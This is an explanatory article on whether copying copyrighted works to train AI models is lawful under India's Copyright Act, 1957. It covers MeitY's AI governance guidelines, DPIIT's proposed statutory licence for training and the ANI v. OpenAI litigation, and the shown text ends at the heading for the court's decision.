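# India's AI governance guidelines and copyright in AI training data

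## What does Indian copyright law say about copying works to train AI?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on very large collections of text, much of it under copyright. In India, the Copyright Act 1957 (the Act) governs the copying of such text. Parliament has amended the Act several times, but never to deal with AI training. Whether a developer may copy an Indian newspaper, book or song into a training set without permission therefore depends on the Act's general provisions on reproduction, research and private use.

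Official bodies have given different answers. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) addressed the question in a draft report in January 2025 and in its final India AI Governance Guidelines that November. In December 2025, a working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), from a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright policy, proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court, in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), refused the Indian news agency ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the court decided the case. ANI has challenged the refusal, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), and the appeal is still pending as of December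 2026.

### Where training makes copies

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It learns those probabilities from a very large number of examples. The DPIIT committee cited a survey of training datasets that together held more than 774.5 terabytes of data.

The Delhi High Court described how developers use such text to build a model. They first collect it, either by downloading web pages with automated programs (crawlers) or by taking pages that somebody else has crawled, as in the Common Crawl archive. Both methods put a copy of each page on the developer's servers. Developers then filter the pages, scoring them for quality and removing toxic or personal material, and convert the rest into a format suitable for machine learning. The US Copyright Office, which the DPIIT committee quoted at length, finds that these steps alone produce several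 copies. Developers make one when they download a work, and more when they move files between storage media, change their format or put them into a filtered subset.

Next, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an ID number. Anyone with the lookup table can turn these numbers back into the article, so they are still a copy of it in a different notation.

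To train the model, the developer then loads the dataset onto fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. The model predicts hidden or upcoming words. Software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the next prediction slightly better. While the model processes a batch, the machine holds the batch's text in memory, creating further, short-lived copies.

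People disagree about whether a trained model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. Those who say they are not point out that copyright protects expression, not facts or ideas, and that the weights record statistical relationships among words. But models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them word for word. A study for the European Parliament concluded in July 2025 that even compressed representations in the weights can be reproductions if someone can reconstruct protected material from them. That November, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics its models had memorised. The status of the weights may not matter much to a claim about training, though, because the earlier stages involve copying whole files. OpenAI admitted in the ANI case that it had stored the agency's articles, at least temporarily.

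### Sections 14 and 51: the owner's right

Section 14 defines copyright as a set of exclusive rights. For a literary work such as a news article, these include the right "to reproduce the work in any material form" (section 14(a)(i)). In the text of the Act published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, reproduction expressly includes "the storing of it in any medium by electronic means". Loading an article onto a server is therefore reproduction, even if no one reads it there. Similar clauses treat the electronic storage of pictures, films and sound recordings the same way, which matters for image and music generators.

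The short-lived batch copies are a harder case. Some American courts have required a copy to last more than a transitory period, and one federal appeals court held that 1.2 seconds of video in a buffer was too brief. Section 14 sets no minimum period. Geist (2026), a Canadian copyright scholar, reports that the Delhi High Court drew no distinction between temporary and permanent copies.

Under section 51, a person infringes copyright by doing, without a licence from the owner or the Registrar of Copyrights, anything that section 14 reserves to the owner. The copier's motive does not matter, and a developer who wants only the statistical patterns in an article has still stored the article. On these two sections alone, copying protected works into a training set without a licence would infringe. But section 14 grants its rights "subject to the provisions of this Act", which include section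 52.

### Section 52 and fair dealing

Section 52(1) lists acts that "shall not constitute an infringement of copyright", and none of its clauses, from (a) to (zc), mentions machine learning. The list includes teachers copying texts in the course of instruction, performances by amateur clubs, music at religious ceremonies and copies in accessible formats for people with disabilities. DPIIT gives the full list on its page *Exceptions To Infringement Under Copyright Act, 1957*, which it updated in July 2026.

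India's list of exceptions is closed, so a defendant must show that the use fits one of its clauses, not merely that it was fair in some general sense. The US fair use provision names some purposes as examples, and courts then weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

Section 52(1)(a)(i) is the most relevant clause for training. It exempts "a fair dealing with any work" other than a computer programme, if the purpose is "private or personal use, including research". Sub-clauses (ii) and (iii) add criticism or review and the reporting of current events. The dealing must therefore be for a listed purpose and must also be fair. The Act does not define "fair", and Indian judges have drawn on the American fair use factors. Some treated them only as a supplement to the statute, while some benches of the Delhi High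 Court have used "fair use" and "fair dealing" interchangeably. The DPIIT committee considered that a developer must still begin by showing how training serves a listed purpose.

Because clause (a) excludes computer programmes, a company that trains a coding model on other people's software does not seem able to rely on the clause for that software. It would have to look to narrower clauses, such as those on back-up copies and interoperability.

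Parliament has loosened the wording of sub-clause (i) twice. In 1957 it read "research or private study". The 1994 amendment changed this to "private use, including research" because, according to the notes on the bill, an unduly narrow reading of "private study" might lead to harassment of the public. In 2012 Parliament added "or personal" and extended clause (a) from literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works to works of any kind. The 1994 change made the status of research ambiguous. Research had been a separate purpose, but because it now follows the word "including", it can be read either as an addition to private use or as one kind of private use. On the second reading, research that is neither private nor personal is not protected.

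The 2012 amendment also added an Explanation that "the storing of any work in any electronic medium" for the purposes in clause (a) "shall not constitute infringement of copyright". This includes incidentally storing a computer programme "which is not itself an infringing copy". The Explanation helps a developer only if the purpose already qualifies, so the question is again whether training counts as private use or research. Grammatically, the phrase about infringing copies seems to qualify only "computer programme", but ANI contended that the first copy of any work must be lawful.

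Neighbouring clauses have tighter conditions:

| Clause of section 52(1) | What it permits | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a)(i) | Fair dealing with any work except a computer programme | "private or personal use, including research" |
| (ad) | Copying or adapting a computer programme from a legally obtained personal copy | "non-commercial personal use" |
| (b) | Transient or incidental storage | The storage is purely a technical step in sending the work electronically or communicating it to the public |
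| (c) | Transient or incidental storage to provide links, access or integration | The owner has not expressly prohibited it, and the person storing has no reason to think the copy infringes |

Parliament used the word "non-commercial" in clause (ad) and in two clauses about public libraries, but left it out of clause (a). That suggests a commercial use can qualify as fair dealing under clause (a). The opposing argument is that a business building a product is not engaged in "private or personal" use, so clause (a) did not need the word. Associations of music companies and digital news publishers, which intervened in the ANI case, argued that the limit in clause (ad) should also apply to clause (a).

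The storage exceptions in clauses (b) and (c) suit the copies that networks make while transmitting a page, or that a service makes in order to link to it. A training corpus kept on a server during weeks of filtering is hard to describe as transient. Batch copies in memory are brief, but they serve training rather than transmission or access. Clause (c), unlike clause (a), also requires the person storing a copy to stop facilitating access for 21 days after a written complaint, while the owner seeks a court order.

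### One news article in a training set

Suppose a company downloads a news report from a site with no paywall, stores it in a training set, and trains a chatbot that it sells by subscription. Copyright does not cover the facts in the report, but it protects the reporter's wording as a literary work, even though the report is free to read. Storing the report is reproduction under section 14(a)(i), and because the company has no licence, the copying infringes copyright under section 51 unless section 52 applies.

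The company can rely only on sub-clause (i), because it is neither reviewing the report nor reporting the news. It would argue that its use is "private" because the training set never leaves its servers and the public sees only the chatbot. The publisher would answer that a subscription product is neither private nor personal. They would also disagree about whether working out the patterns of a language from millions of articles is "research", and whether research has to be private to count. Even if the company won those arguments, it would still have to show that the dealing was "fair". It copied the entire report, which counts against it, and a judge would also consider whether the chatbot takes readers away from the news site. Reasonable lawyers can read these words either way, and officials and judges have since read them differently.

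### Text and data mining

India's Copyright Act has no exception for text and data mining (TDM), as the DPIIT committee acknowledged. TDM is the automated analysis of large bodies of works to find patterns, and it normally requires copying them. Some legislatures have passed TDM exceptions that allow this copying without permission, and some of these let owners opt out.

Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*, a law firm's guide to the law as of May 2026, summarises the main foreign rules. Article 4 of the European Union's Directive 2019/790 permits text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner has opted out through a machine-readable signal. Japan's Article 30-4, which dates from a 2018 amendment, covers commercial and non-commercial training and gives owners no opt-out. Singapore's section 244 permits "computational data analysis" for either purpose if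 the user has lawful access to the works. The United Kingdom's section 29A covers only non-commercial research. The company with the news report would probably be safe in Japan and Singapore. In the EU, it would depend on whether the publisher had opted out, and the British exception would not help the company.

An opt-out would have some precedent in Indian law. Section 52(1)(m) lets newspapers and magazines reprint articles on current economic, political, social or religious topics unless the author has expressly reserved that right.

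### The government's position in February 2024

Before the recent reports, the government held that the Act needed no change. SpicyIP's *Union Minister of State for Commerce and Industry clarifies Current IPR Regime* (2024) records that members of Parliament had asked about copyright infringement by generative AI. Som Parkash, then the junior commerce minister, replied in writing in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house. According to Indian Broadcasting World's *Existing rules adequate to tackle AI-generated content IPRs*, he said that existing law was well equipped for AI-generated works and that there was no proposal to amend it for them.

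In a statement of 9 February, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Indian government says copyright framework fit for purpose for AI* (2024), the ministry said that users of generative AI must obtain permission to use works commercially "if such use is not covered under the fair dealing exceptions". Rediff's *No Plans for Separate IPRs for AI-Generated Content* reported the permission requirement without that condition, which makes the position sound stricter than it was. The minister described the Act accurately but did not say whether training counts as fair dealing. Less than two years later, DPIIT had come to regard the same law as insufficient, as Aggarwal (2026) observed in *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*.

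### Who does what

MeitY makes policy on AI and issued both the draft report and the final guidelines. DPIIT, part of the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, is responsible for copyright. *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) notes that DPIIT oversees the Copyright Office. In April 2025, DPIIT set up a committee to examine whether the Act was adequate, and MeitY sent it a submission. Only Parliament can amend the Act, so neither MeitY nor DPIIT can change section 52 by publishing guidelines or a working paper. The compulsory licence would require an amendment.

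In the meantime, courts interpret the existing law case by case. A single judge issued the Delhi High Court's July 2026 ruling on an application for interim relief. Its reading of section 52 is therefore prima facie, a first view of the evidence that does not bind the court at trial.

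## What did the draft report and the final guidelines say about AI training?

### Who wrote the two documents

Two bodies with some members in common wrote MeitY's documents. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, the government formed an advisory group on AI in 2023, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of that group wrote the draft report. Hindustan Times' *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025) and *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a briefing by the business forum USISPF, both report that Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras headed the subcommittee. The newspaper reports that the subcommittee was formed on 9 November 2023, while the briefing gives that date for the advisory group.

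MeitY published the draft in January 2025, took comments until 27 February and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July it appointed a committee to review them and write the final guidelines. Ravindran chaired this committee as well, and at least two other members of the subcommittee, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, joined it. MeitY released the final guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025).

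### The draft report's reading of section 52

Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025), in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, quote much of the draft's passage on training. The subcommittee started from the copyright owner's exclusive right to store and copy a work. It reasoned that building a training dataset from copyrighted works without the owners' approval "can lead to infringement". On this reasoning, the risk arises when the dataset is compiled, before any model exists. USISPF's summary wrongly placed the risk in the model's output.

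The subcommittee then turned to the exceptions. Indian law, it wrote, has "a very closed list" of permitted uses, and section 52(1)(a)(i) is "extremely narrow". It divided research as follows:

- Commercial research is not exempt.
- Not-for-profit research by an institution is not exempt either.
- Not-for-profit research for personal or private use is exempt, provided it does not compete with the copyrighted work.

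Suppose a company, a university laboratory and a student working alone at home each train a model on the same newspaper archive. Only the student could rely on the exception, and only if the model did not compete with the newspaper. The laboratory would need permission even if it gave its model away. On this reading, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras would also need permission.

The subcommittee's draft also discussed liability for AI systems in general. It suggested giving everyone in the supply chain a unique digital identity, so that regulators could trace who did what and the parties could divide liability by contract. It also noted that AI providers cannot assume they have "safe harbour", the immunity that online platforms enjoy for other people's content, because they often select or modify the content. Neither point settles who is liable when one company compiles a dataset and another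 trains on it.

On policy, the subcommittee asked whether developers should be able to train on bulk datasets without each owner's approval and, if so, under what conditions and with what guardrails for owners. It also asked whether the scope of the owner's rights needs clarifying. It evidently thought existing law required approval, since otherwise the first question would hardly arise, but it did not recommend an amendment. Rishikaa and Singh (2025) report in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* that the subcommittee placed training on copyrighted material among the areas that needed a policy position before anyone proposed rules for them.

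### Comments on the draft

The most direct objection came from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. In *Comments and recommendations to the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025) called the presumption that training infringes copyright "premature and unfounded". They argued that training is a "non-expressive" use because the developer copies the work but does not present its expression to an audience. They also disputed the description of section 52 as a closed list. They said that most of its clauses cover specific acts but the fair dealing clause is more open-ended, which makes the Indian system a hybrid.

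The first argument fits poorly with the Act's wording, because section 14 treats electronic storage as reproduction whatever its purpose. The non-expressive character of training is therefore better evidence that a dealing is fair than that no copying took place. The second argument is stronger, because a judge applying clause (a) must decide whether a use was fair, which cannot be determined from a list. But the use must still fall within a listed purpose.

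The three authors also argued that India should work towards suitable copyright exceptions if it wants to develop its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. They suggested that lawmakers could distinguish between types of work and consider public-interest purposes.

Nandita Saikia, in incontentlaw's *Priorities and Power* (2025), agreed with the subcommittee that training needs a licence in all but a few circumstances, but thought the exceptions less rigid than the draft suggested. Indian courts have accepted "transformative use", which gives the work a new purpose or character, as a defence even though section 52 does not mention it. Judges and policymakers could therefore work out tests for when training is fair.

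Under the tests Saikia sketched, the works would have to be lawfully open to the public, and owners could block scraping much as they can now block search engines. The AI would have to be open, and its output could not replicate works in the training data or imitate the style of particular creators. Developers could then use most blog and social media posts, but not most work that authors sell. Saikia thought licensing everything was unworkable, partly because some owners want to stay anonymous. Survivors of sexual assault who write anonymously, for example, would have to identify themselves to collect what might be a trivial fee.

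Some respondents wanted owners to have more control. In their *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), students at the Cell for Law and Technology, NLIU Bhopal, asked for a clear way for people and organisations to opt out when developers train on publicly available data. They raised this under privacy rather than copyright, but the proposal resembles the European rule. They also objected that the draft covered copyright but neglected patents and trademarks.

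In *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the Internet Governance Project preferred to leave many questions of liability to contracts, and pointed to the licences that developers already sign for training data. This works for publishers that have negotiated a deal, but a publisher whose pages a crawler has already copied without one has no contract to enforce.

Several commenters complained that the draft was vague. Dadhich and colleagues wrote that it failed to clarify fair dealing, and Rishikaa and Singh wrote that it mentioned key issues without exploring them in detail. This criticism seems a little unfair about the existing law, because the subcommittee had taken quite a definite view of section 52, but it fits the policy questions much better.

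### The copyright passage in the final guidelines

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) discusses copyright in section 2.3, on policy and regulation. Copyright is one of four areas where the guidelines say deliberations are already under way, along with the classification of AI systems, data protection and content authentication.

The final guidelines describe fair dealing under section 52 as "restricted to non-commercial use" and unavailable for organisational or institutional research. The exceptions therefore "may not cover many types of modern AI training".

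The committee then gave the case for wider access. It said developers train on large collections of public data to make models more accurate, relevant and inclusive. Some groups want a text and data mining exception, and the committee noted that the EU, Japan, Singapore and the UK had adopted the approach "in varying capacities". These exceptions differ widely, and the British one covers only non-commercial research.

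The committee suggested that DPIIT's committee "may consider" a balanced approach that "enables Text and Data Mining" to foster innovation, with provisions to protect copyright holders. It did not say whether this approach should cover commercial developers, let copyright holders opt out or require anyone to pay them. Japan's rule, which has no opt-out, and the EU's, which has one, would both fit the suggestion. The committee was awaiting DPIIT's detailed recommendations.

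The overview at the front of the guidelines is more direct, giving copyright as an example of a law that may need amending "to enable the large-scale training of AI models", with adequate protection for copyright holders and for people whose personal data developers use. The corresponding recommendation, at the end of section 2.3, is to "consider targeted legislative amendments to encourage innovation". It again gives copyright as an example but does not mention text and data mining. The action plan puts proposals for legal amendments in the short term and the amendments themselves, "as may be needed", in the medium term, but gives no dates.

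The government has its own interest in training data because it is supporting four startups that are building Indian foundation models, and pays up to a quarter of their computing costs. It also runs AIKosh, a platform where organisations share datasets and keep control over how others use them. AIKosh held 1,500 datasets in August 2025 and, according to the government's press office, PIB, more than 9,500 by February 2026. A developer who trains on a dataset with the copyright owner's permission doesn't need section 52, but the copyright problem remains for newspapers and books that nobody has contributed to AIKosh.

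### What changed between the two

| Issue | Draft report, January 2025 | Final guidelines, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial research | Outside the exception | Outside the exception |
| Institutional research | Outside, even if not-for-profit | Outside |
| Personal research that competes with the original work | Outside | Not addressed |
| Training without each owner's approval | An open question | TDM suggested, with protection for owners |
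| Amending the Act | No recommendation | Recommended for consideration |
| Next step | Public comment | DPIIT's committee |

The final guidelines interpret section 52 almost as the draft report did, despite objections from the Centre for Internet and Society, perhaps partly because the two drafting bodies shared members. The conclusion is softer, however. The draft report called the exception "extremely narrow", while the guidelines say it "may not cover" much AI training.

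The larger change was in policy. The subcommittee had asked whether to allow bulk training without individual approval, and the drafting committee leaned towards allowing it. It reported "strong and divergent views" from technology companies, news publishers, creators and civil society, but did not explain which of their arguments had persuaded it. It left the legality of training and the copyright status of AI output to DPIIT's committee, which was already examining both.

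### Is fair dealing limited to non-commercial use?

Neither "non-commercial" nor "institutional" appears in section 52(1)(a)(i) of the Act, although Parliament used "non-commercial" in other clauses of the section. The drafting committee presented an interpretation as if it were the text. Its copyright passage cites academic articles and press reports, but no judgments.

The interpretation has a respectable argument behind it, since a company that trains a model in order to sell access to it is hardly making private or personal use of a book. But that argument rules out the company because its use is not private, rather than because it is commercial. A bank that trains a model on trade journals and lets only its own analysts use it has a commercial purpose, yet it could argue that its use is private. The committee's rule would exclude the bank outright, even though the bank has an argument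 under the Act, if perhaps not a winning one.

The exclusion of institutional research has a similar weakness. A university laboratory that keeps its model to itself might argue that its research is private, and a judge who treated research as a separate purpose would not need to ask whether it was private. The draft's condition that personal research must not compete with the original also fits badly as a separate requirement, because a judge would normally weigh harm to the work's market when deciding whether the dealing was fair.

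Others treated the issue as open. Wolters Kluwer's *Does Human Learning equal Machine Learning?*, written before the ruling in the ANI case, reports that both of the court's independent advisers discussed whether building datasets and training on them could count as private or personal use, including research. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court interpreted section 52 in a way that contradicted the guidelines.

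### What the guidelines change in law

The guidelines contain principles, recommendations and voluntary measures, and do not change the law. The committee left any change to the Act to a later amendment. Its support for TDM is therefore no defence to an infringement claim, and publishers cannot enforce its narrow reading of fair dealing.

In the meantime, the committee told developers to comply with all Indian laws, including copyright law. If its account of section 52 is right, developers need permission to use most of the copyrighted text in a commercial training set. An annex that matches AI harms to existing laws lists the Copyright Act as applying to the unauthorised use of protected material in AI-generated content, but it has no entry for copying such material to train a model. It does have one for training on personal data without consent.

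The suggestion of a TDM exception did not bind MeitY either. Bansal (2025) reported in *MeitY Backs Mandatory AI Copyright Licensing* that the ministry's submission to DPIIT's committee had backed a statutory licence for training. The committee took a similar position in December 2025, rejecting a TDM exception and proposing a mandatory blanket licence (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Generative AI copyright licensing One Nation One License One Payment framework*, 2025).

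## How would the proposed compulsory licence work, and what are the objections?

### The committee and its brief

DPIIT set up its committee by an office memorandum of 28 April 2025, according to BananaIP's *Government of India Constitutes Committee on AI and Copyright*. The committee had eight members from government, academia and industry, according to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*. Some came from Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology companies. DPIIT asked the committee to recommend any changes the Act needed. The members decided to cover training in Part 1 of their working paper and AI outputs in Part 2.

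Before writing Part 1, the committee consulted the technology and content industries. Most technology companies wanted an exception that would let them train on copyrighted works without permission or payment, and a few accepted that owners should be able to opt out. The content companies unanimously wanted voluntary licences. The committee's majority recommended neither an exception nor voluntary licensing.

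DPIIT's committee expressly declined to "offer definitive conclusions" on whether AI training infringes copyright under current law or qualifies as fair dealing. It said only that there were "strong reasons to believe" that training may raise infringement concerns. It still wanted Parliament to act, because interim rulings set no precedent, appeals could take years and other High Courts need not follow the Delhi High Court. Commentators have disagreed about whether the committee thinks training is infringement. *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at Jindal Global Law School, treats the proposal as assuming that it is.

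### Why the committee rejected the alternatives

Widening the fair dealing clause would have been the smallest change to the Act. The committee rejected it because fair dealing is a defence, which each developer would still have to prove on the facts of its own case. That is a good reason not to rely on a loosely worded clause, but a much weaker reason to reject an exception that explicitly covers AI training.

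The committee's main objection to a TDM exception without an opt-out was that authors would receive nothing while AI products competed with them. It expected that people would create less as a result, and that later models would have to train on machine-made material. It cited research published by Harvard Business Review that found writing jobs fell by 30% and coding jobs by 20% after ChatGPT's launch. These figures measure demand for people's labour, not sales of existing books or songs, so they support the committee's prediction only indirectly.

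The committee also reported an economic argument against paying royalties for AI training. Copyright exists to encourage new works, but a working paper from the think tank Bruegel argued that these royalties would be a windfall for owners who had made their works for other markets. A study for the recording industry's international federation replied that AI-generated music can displace creators' main income, and that developers need a continuing supply of new work.

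The committee also objected to an opt-out. Small creators may not know that they can opt out, and they have little means of checking whether a developer complied. The usual signal is a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid, but the website controls that file, and authors often do not control the sites that carry their work. The signal is also lost once somebody copies a work and strips out its metadata. Owners could police an opt-out only if developers disclosed their training data in detail, which the committee thought would be burdensome and might expose trade secrets. It also worried that if many owners opted out, the remaining data would be less representative. The concerns about too few and too many opt-outs may be compatible, since large publishers might opt out while individual writers do not.

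Voluntary licensing would give owners the most control. Its supporters pointed to OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, News Corp and Le Monde, among others. The committee answered that online material may have a billion different owners, and that nobody could negotiate with them all. Some would refuse, leaving gaps in the data, and new companies would have to buy licences for material that established ones had already collected. The existing deals show that large publishers can negotiate with large developers, but they are weak evidence that others could do the same.

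Extended collective licensing reduces the number of negotiations. An organisation representing a group such as authors agrees terms with a developer, and the law extends the agreement to authors who are not members, usually with a right to opt out. The US Copyright Office suggested extended licensing as a fallback and preferred collective licensing to a compulsory licence, whose rates are hard to change once set. The Indian committee feared that these organisations would insist on high royalties, which start-ups could least afford. India also had only four registered copyright societies, so developers would still have had to find individual owners in many fields.

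That left statutory licensing, where the law gives permission and an authority sets the price. The Act already allows this for cover versions of songs (section 31C) and for radio and television broadcasting (section 31D). But setting rates for broadcasting has taken years, and users have to identify and pay individual owners. The committee therefore combined a statutory licence with a single body to collect the money, and called this a "hybrid model".

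### From training to royalties

A developer would first need lawful access to a work, either by paying the ordinary price or because the work was free to read. It could then train on the work without asking anyone, and the owner could not refuse. The licence would not allow developers to break technical protections or get round a paywall.

The developer would pay nothing at the training stage. Once it began earning money from the system, it would owe an annual royalty, set as a percentage of the system's gross global revenue, excluding taxes. Because the royalty would be based on revenue, a company that was still losing money would have to pay, although the committee at one point described owners as being paid once a system "generates profits". MeitY had asked for a minimum revenue threshold, but the majority thought it unnecessary because a start-up with little revenue would owe little.

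The working paper does not propose a percentage. A government-appointed committee of officials and legal, economic and technical experts, with one member from CRCAT and one representing developers, would set the rate and review it every three years. Anyone affected could challenge it in court. The paper supports a flat rate on the grounds that there is no known reliable way to measure how much each work contributes to a generative model. As a precedent, it cites a case in which Indian FM stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. If part of the training data was the developer's own, or came under a private licence, the royalty would fall in proportion.

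The developer would file a disclosure form with CRCAT, stating what kinds of work it had used (text, music, images and so on), where it got them and whether they were, for example, news or fiction. It would not have to list individual works. CRCAT would use the form to help divide the money among classes of work, but a novelist could rarely tell from it whether the developer had used her book.

CRCAT would be a non-profit body made up of organisations, one for each class of work. Each organisation would receive its class's share of the royalties and pay the owners who had registered works in a public database, including owners who were not its members. Owners would register details such as the title, author and date, so that a book published after a model was trained would not earn a share of that model's royalties. An owner who never registered would receive nothing, even if the developer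 had used her work. If a class had no organisation, CRCAT would hold its money for three years and then move it to a welfare fund for creators in that field.

Developers that had already trained commercial systems would also have to pay. The committee called this obligation retroactive, but did not say whether it would cover revenue earned before the amendment. If a developer denied using third-party works and a copyright owner sued with a prima facie case, the developer would have to prove that it had used none. Courts could still grant injunctions, for example against a company that refused to pay.

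### A hypothetical payment

Suppose a developer earns ₹1,000 crore in a year (a crore is ten million) and the rate is 1%, both invented figures. The developer would owe ₹10 crore. If it trained only on text and owners had registered one million literary works, an equal split would come to ₹100 per work before administrative costs.

The committee would count works rather than people, so a newspaper with 50,000 registered articles would receive ₹50 lakh (five million rupees) and a novelist with one book would receive ₹100.

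The organisations could instead pay more for works with a higher market value. In the committee's illustration, high-value works share 60% of the money, medium-value works 30% and low-value works 10%, according to a score based on website traffic, licensing, citations, awards and social media. With an invented split of the same million works, the payments would be:

| Band | Share of ₹10 crore | Registered works | Payment per work |
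| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High value | ₹6 crore | 100,000 | ₹600 |
| Medium value | ₹3 crore | 300,000 | ₹100 |
| Low value | ₹1 crore | 600,000 | about ₹17 |

A higher rate or more developers would raise these amounts, and more registrations would lower them.

### Nasscom's dissent and the loss of consent

Nasscom's members dissented in August 2025, asking for a text and data mining (TDM) exception that would cover both commercial and non-commercial training if the developer had lawful access to the works. A developer that unknowingly used an infringing source would still be protected, but if the source was risky, the developer would also need to have had no reasonable grounds for suspicion. Owners could opt out through a machine-readable signal for works freely available online and through contracts for other works. Like the Centre for Internet and Society, Nasscom regarded training as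 a non-expressive use. MeitY's final guidelines also leaned towards enabling TDM, but without this detail.

The majority answered with its general criticisms of opt-outs. These are fair, but Nasscom's plan would at least let a newspaper that understood the system keep its archive out of a model, which the majority's plan would not allow. However, an owner who did nothing would lose both control and payment under Nasscom's plan, whereas under the majority's they could still register later and collect royalties.

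For many owners, consent is the main issue. The committee replied that a right to refuse would leave gaps in the data and make models more biased, and that India already has statutory licences. But Sections 31C and 31D are limited precedents because each covers a particular use, while the new licence would apply to every class of work.

The Cyril Shroff Centre warned that owners might respond by putting more of their work behind paywalls, which would leave the public with less to read. Paywalls would not restore owners' control either, since a developer could buy a subscription and train on the work behind them. The Centre suggested letting owners opt out of the statutory licence. It expected fewer to do so than would opt out of a TDM exception, because those who stayed in would be paid. This seems a sensible compromise, though it would bring back the checking and enforcement problems that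 led the committee to reject opt-outs.

### Small payments and high costs

The Centre also doubted that the scheme would do much for creators. Even a large sum, divided among millions of people, might leave each with too little to encourage new work. The member organisations would have to verify authorship, remove duplicates and settle competing claims. Paying by value would concentrate the money, but the Centre expected the valuations to be subjective and possibly biased.

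The committee accepted that distributing royalties would be hard at first. It proposed digital watermarking and fingerprinting to catch false claims, a grievance system, and a few years for the organisations to build capacity. It thought that denying creators royalties because of problems in paying them would be short-sighted. This response addresses the complaint about administration better than the complaint that payments would be too small. If the typical payment is ₹100, it will not be an incentive to write a book, however well the system is run.

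### Global revenue and training abroad

To justify sharing revenue with Indian creators, the committee noted that India is a large market for AI and contributes directly to developers' income. This supports a royalty on Indian revenue, but it does not explain why a company that earns 5% of its revenue in India should also pay on the other 95%. The Centre objected that charging royalties on global revenue conflicts with the territorial nature of copyright and is not clearly connected to the harm owners suffer. It also creates a practical problem, because if fifty countries each charged 1% of global revenue, developers would owe half their revenue in royalties.

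A second problem is that the Act applies only in India. Training copies are stored on the developer's servers, and the Centre argued that if those servers are abroad, training does not infringe copyright in India, even if the company later sells the finished model there. Developers could avoid the licence by training elsewhere, and those already abroad would have a reason to stay. An Indian start-up that trained at home would then pay a royalty that its foreign competitors did not, although the committee had wanted a level playing field.

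The committee hardly addressed cases where the developer and the training are outside India. It acknowledged that owners might find it harder to enforce payment in these cases, and treated this as a reason to keep injunctions available. Parliament might try to solve the problem by attaching the royalty to the sale of AI services in India rather than to the copying, but the result would be closer to a levy on services than a copyright licence.

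### Past use of pirated copies

Developers would have to pay for past training too, but the requirement of lawful access would apply only in future. The Centre said this would give a "clean chit", or clearance, to developers that had trained on pirated works, provided they now paid and filed the form. The committee had left past conduct for the courts to decide under existing law. The Centre thought that would not work, because a judge applying a retroactive licence would have to find no infringement.

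Whether the objection succeeds depends on how Parliament words the amendment. The amendment could license past training while preserving claims over how the developer obtained its copies. An American judge made a similar distinction in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case the committee discussed. He held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but sent the claims over pirated copies to trial. Anthropic later reportedly settled for $1.5 billion.

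Developers have their own objection to retroactive payment. Those who believed training was lawful would have to pay for training they did before the law changed, and they might have chosen different data had they known they would be charged.

### Paying for what may already be lawful

If training is fair dealing, a developer does not need a licence. The Centre argued that designing a compulsory licence was therefore premature before any Indian court had found infringement. The argument became stronger in July 2026, when the Delhi High Court treated OpenAI's training as fair dealing in an interim order (Kishor, 2026, *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*). According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court also considered that needing licences from multiple sources would make developing language models unviable.

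The committee had partly anticipated an adverse interim ruling. It wanted legislation because such rulings settle little. Parliament can also require payment for a use that current law allows, but the Centre pointed out that it would have to do so explicitly, or a developer could plead fair dealing and refuse to pay. The Centre also feared that, if this defence survived, a company that scraped its own training data might escape the royalty while a smaller one that bought a dataset might not, because the seller's commercial copying is harder to defend as private use.

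The policy debate and the litigation overlap closely. Scaria, who asked in the title of his critique whether the proposal was an "AI tax", was also one of the independent advisers the Delhi High Court appointed in *ANI v. OpenAI*.

### After the consultation

DPIIT published Part 1 on 8 December 2025 with a 30-day comment period, which it later extended to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). Part 2 is to cover whether AI outputs can have copyright, who their author would be, whether moral rights apply and who is liable when an output infringes. Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights* reported that in December 2025 a senior official expected Part 2 in about two months. On 4 October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent,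 second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had yet to prepare it. Parliament has not amended the Act to create the licence, so developers owe no royalties under it.

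## What did the Delhi High Court decide in ANI v. OpenAI?

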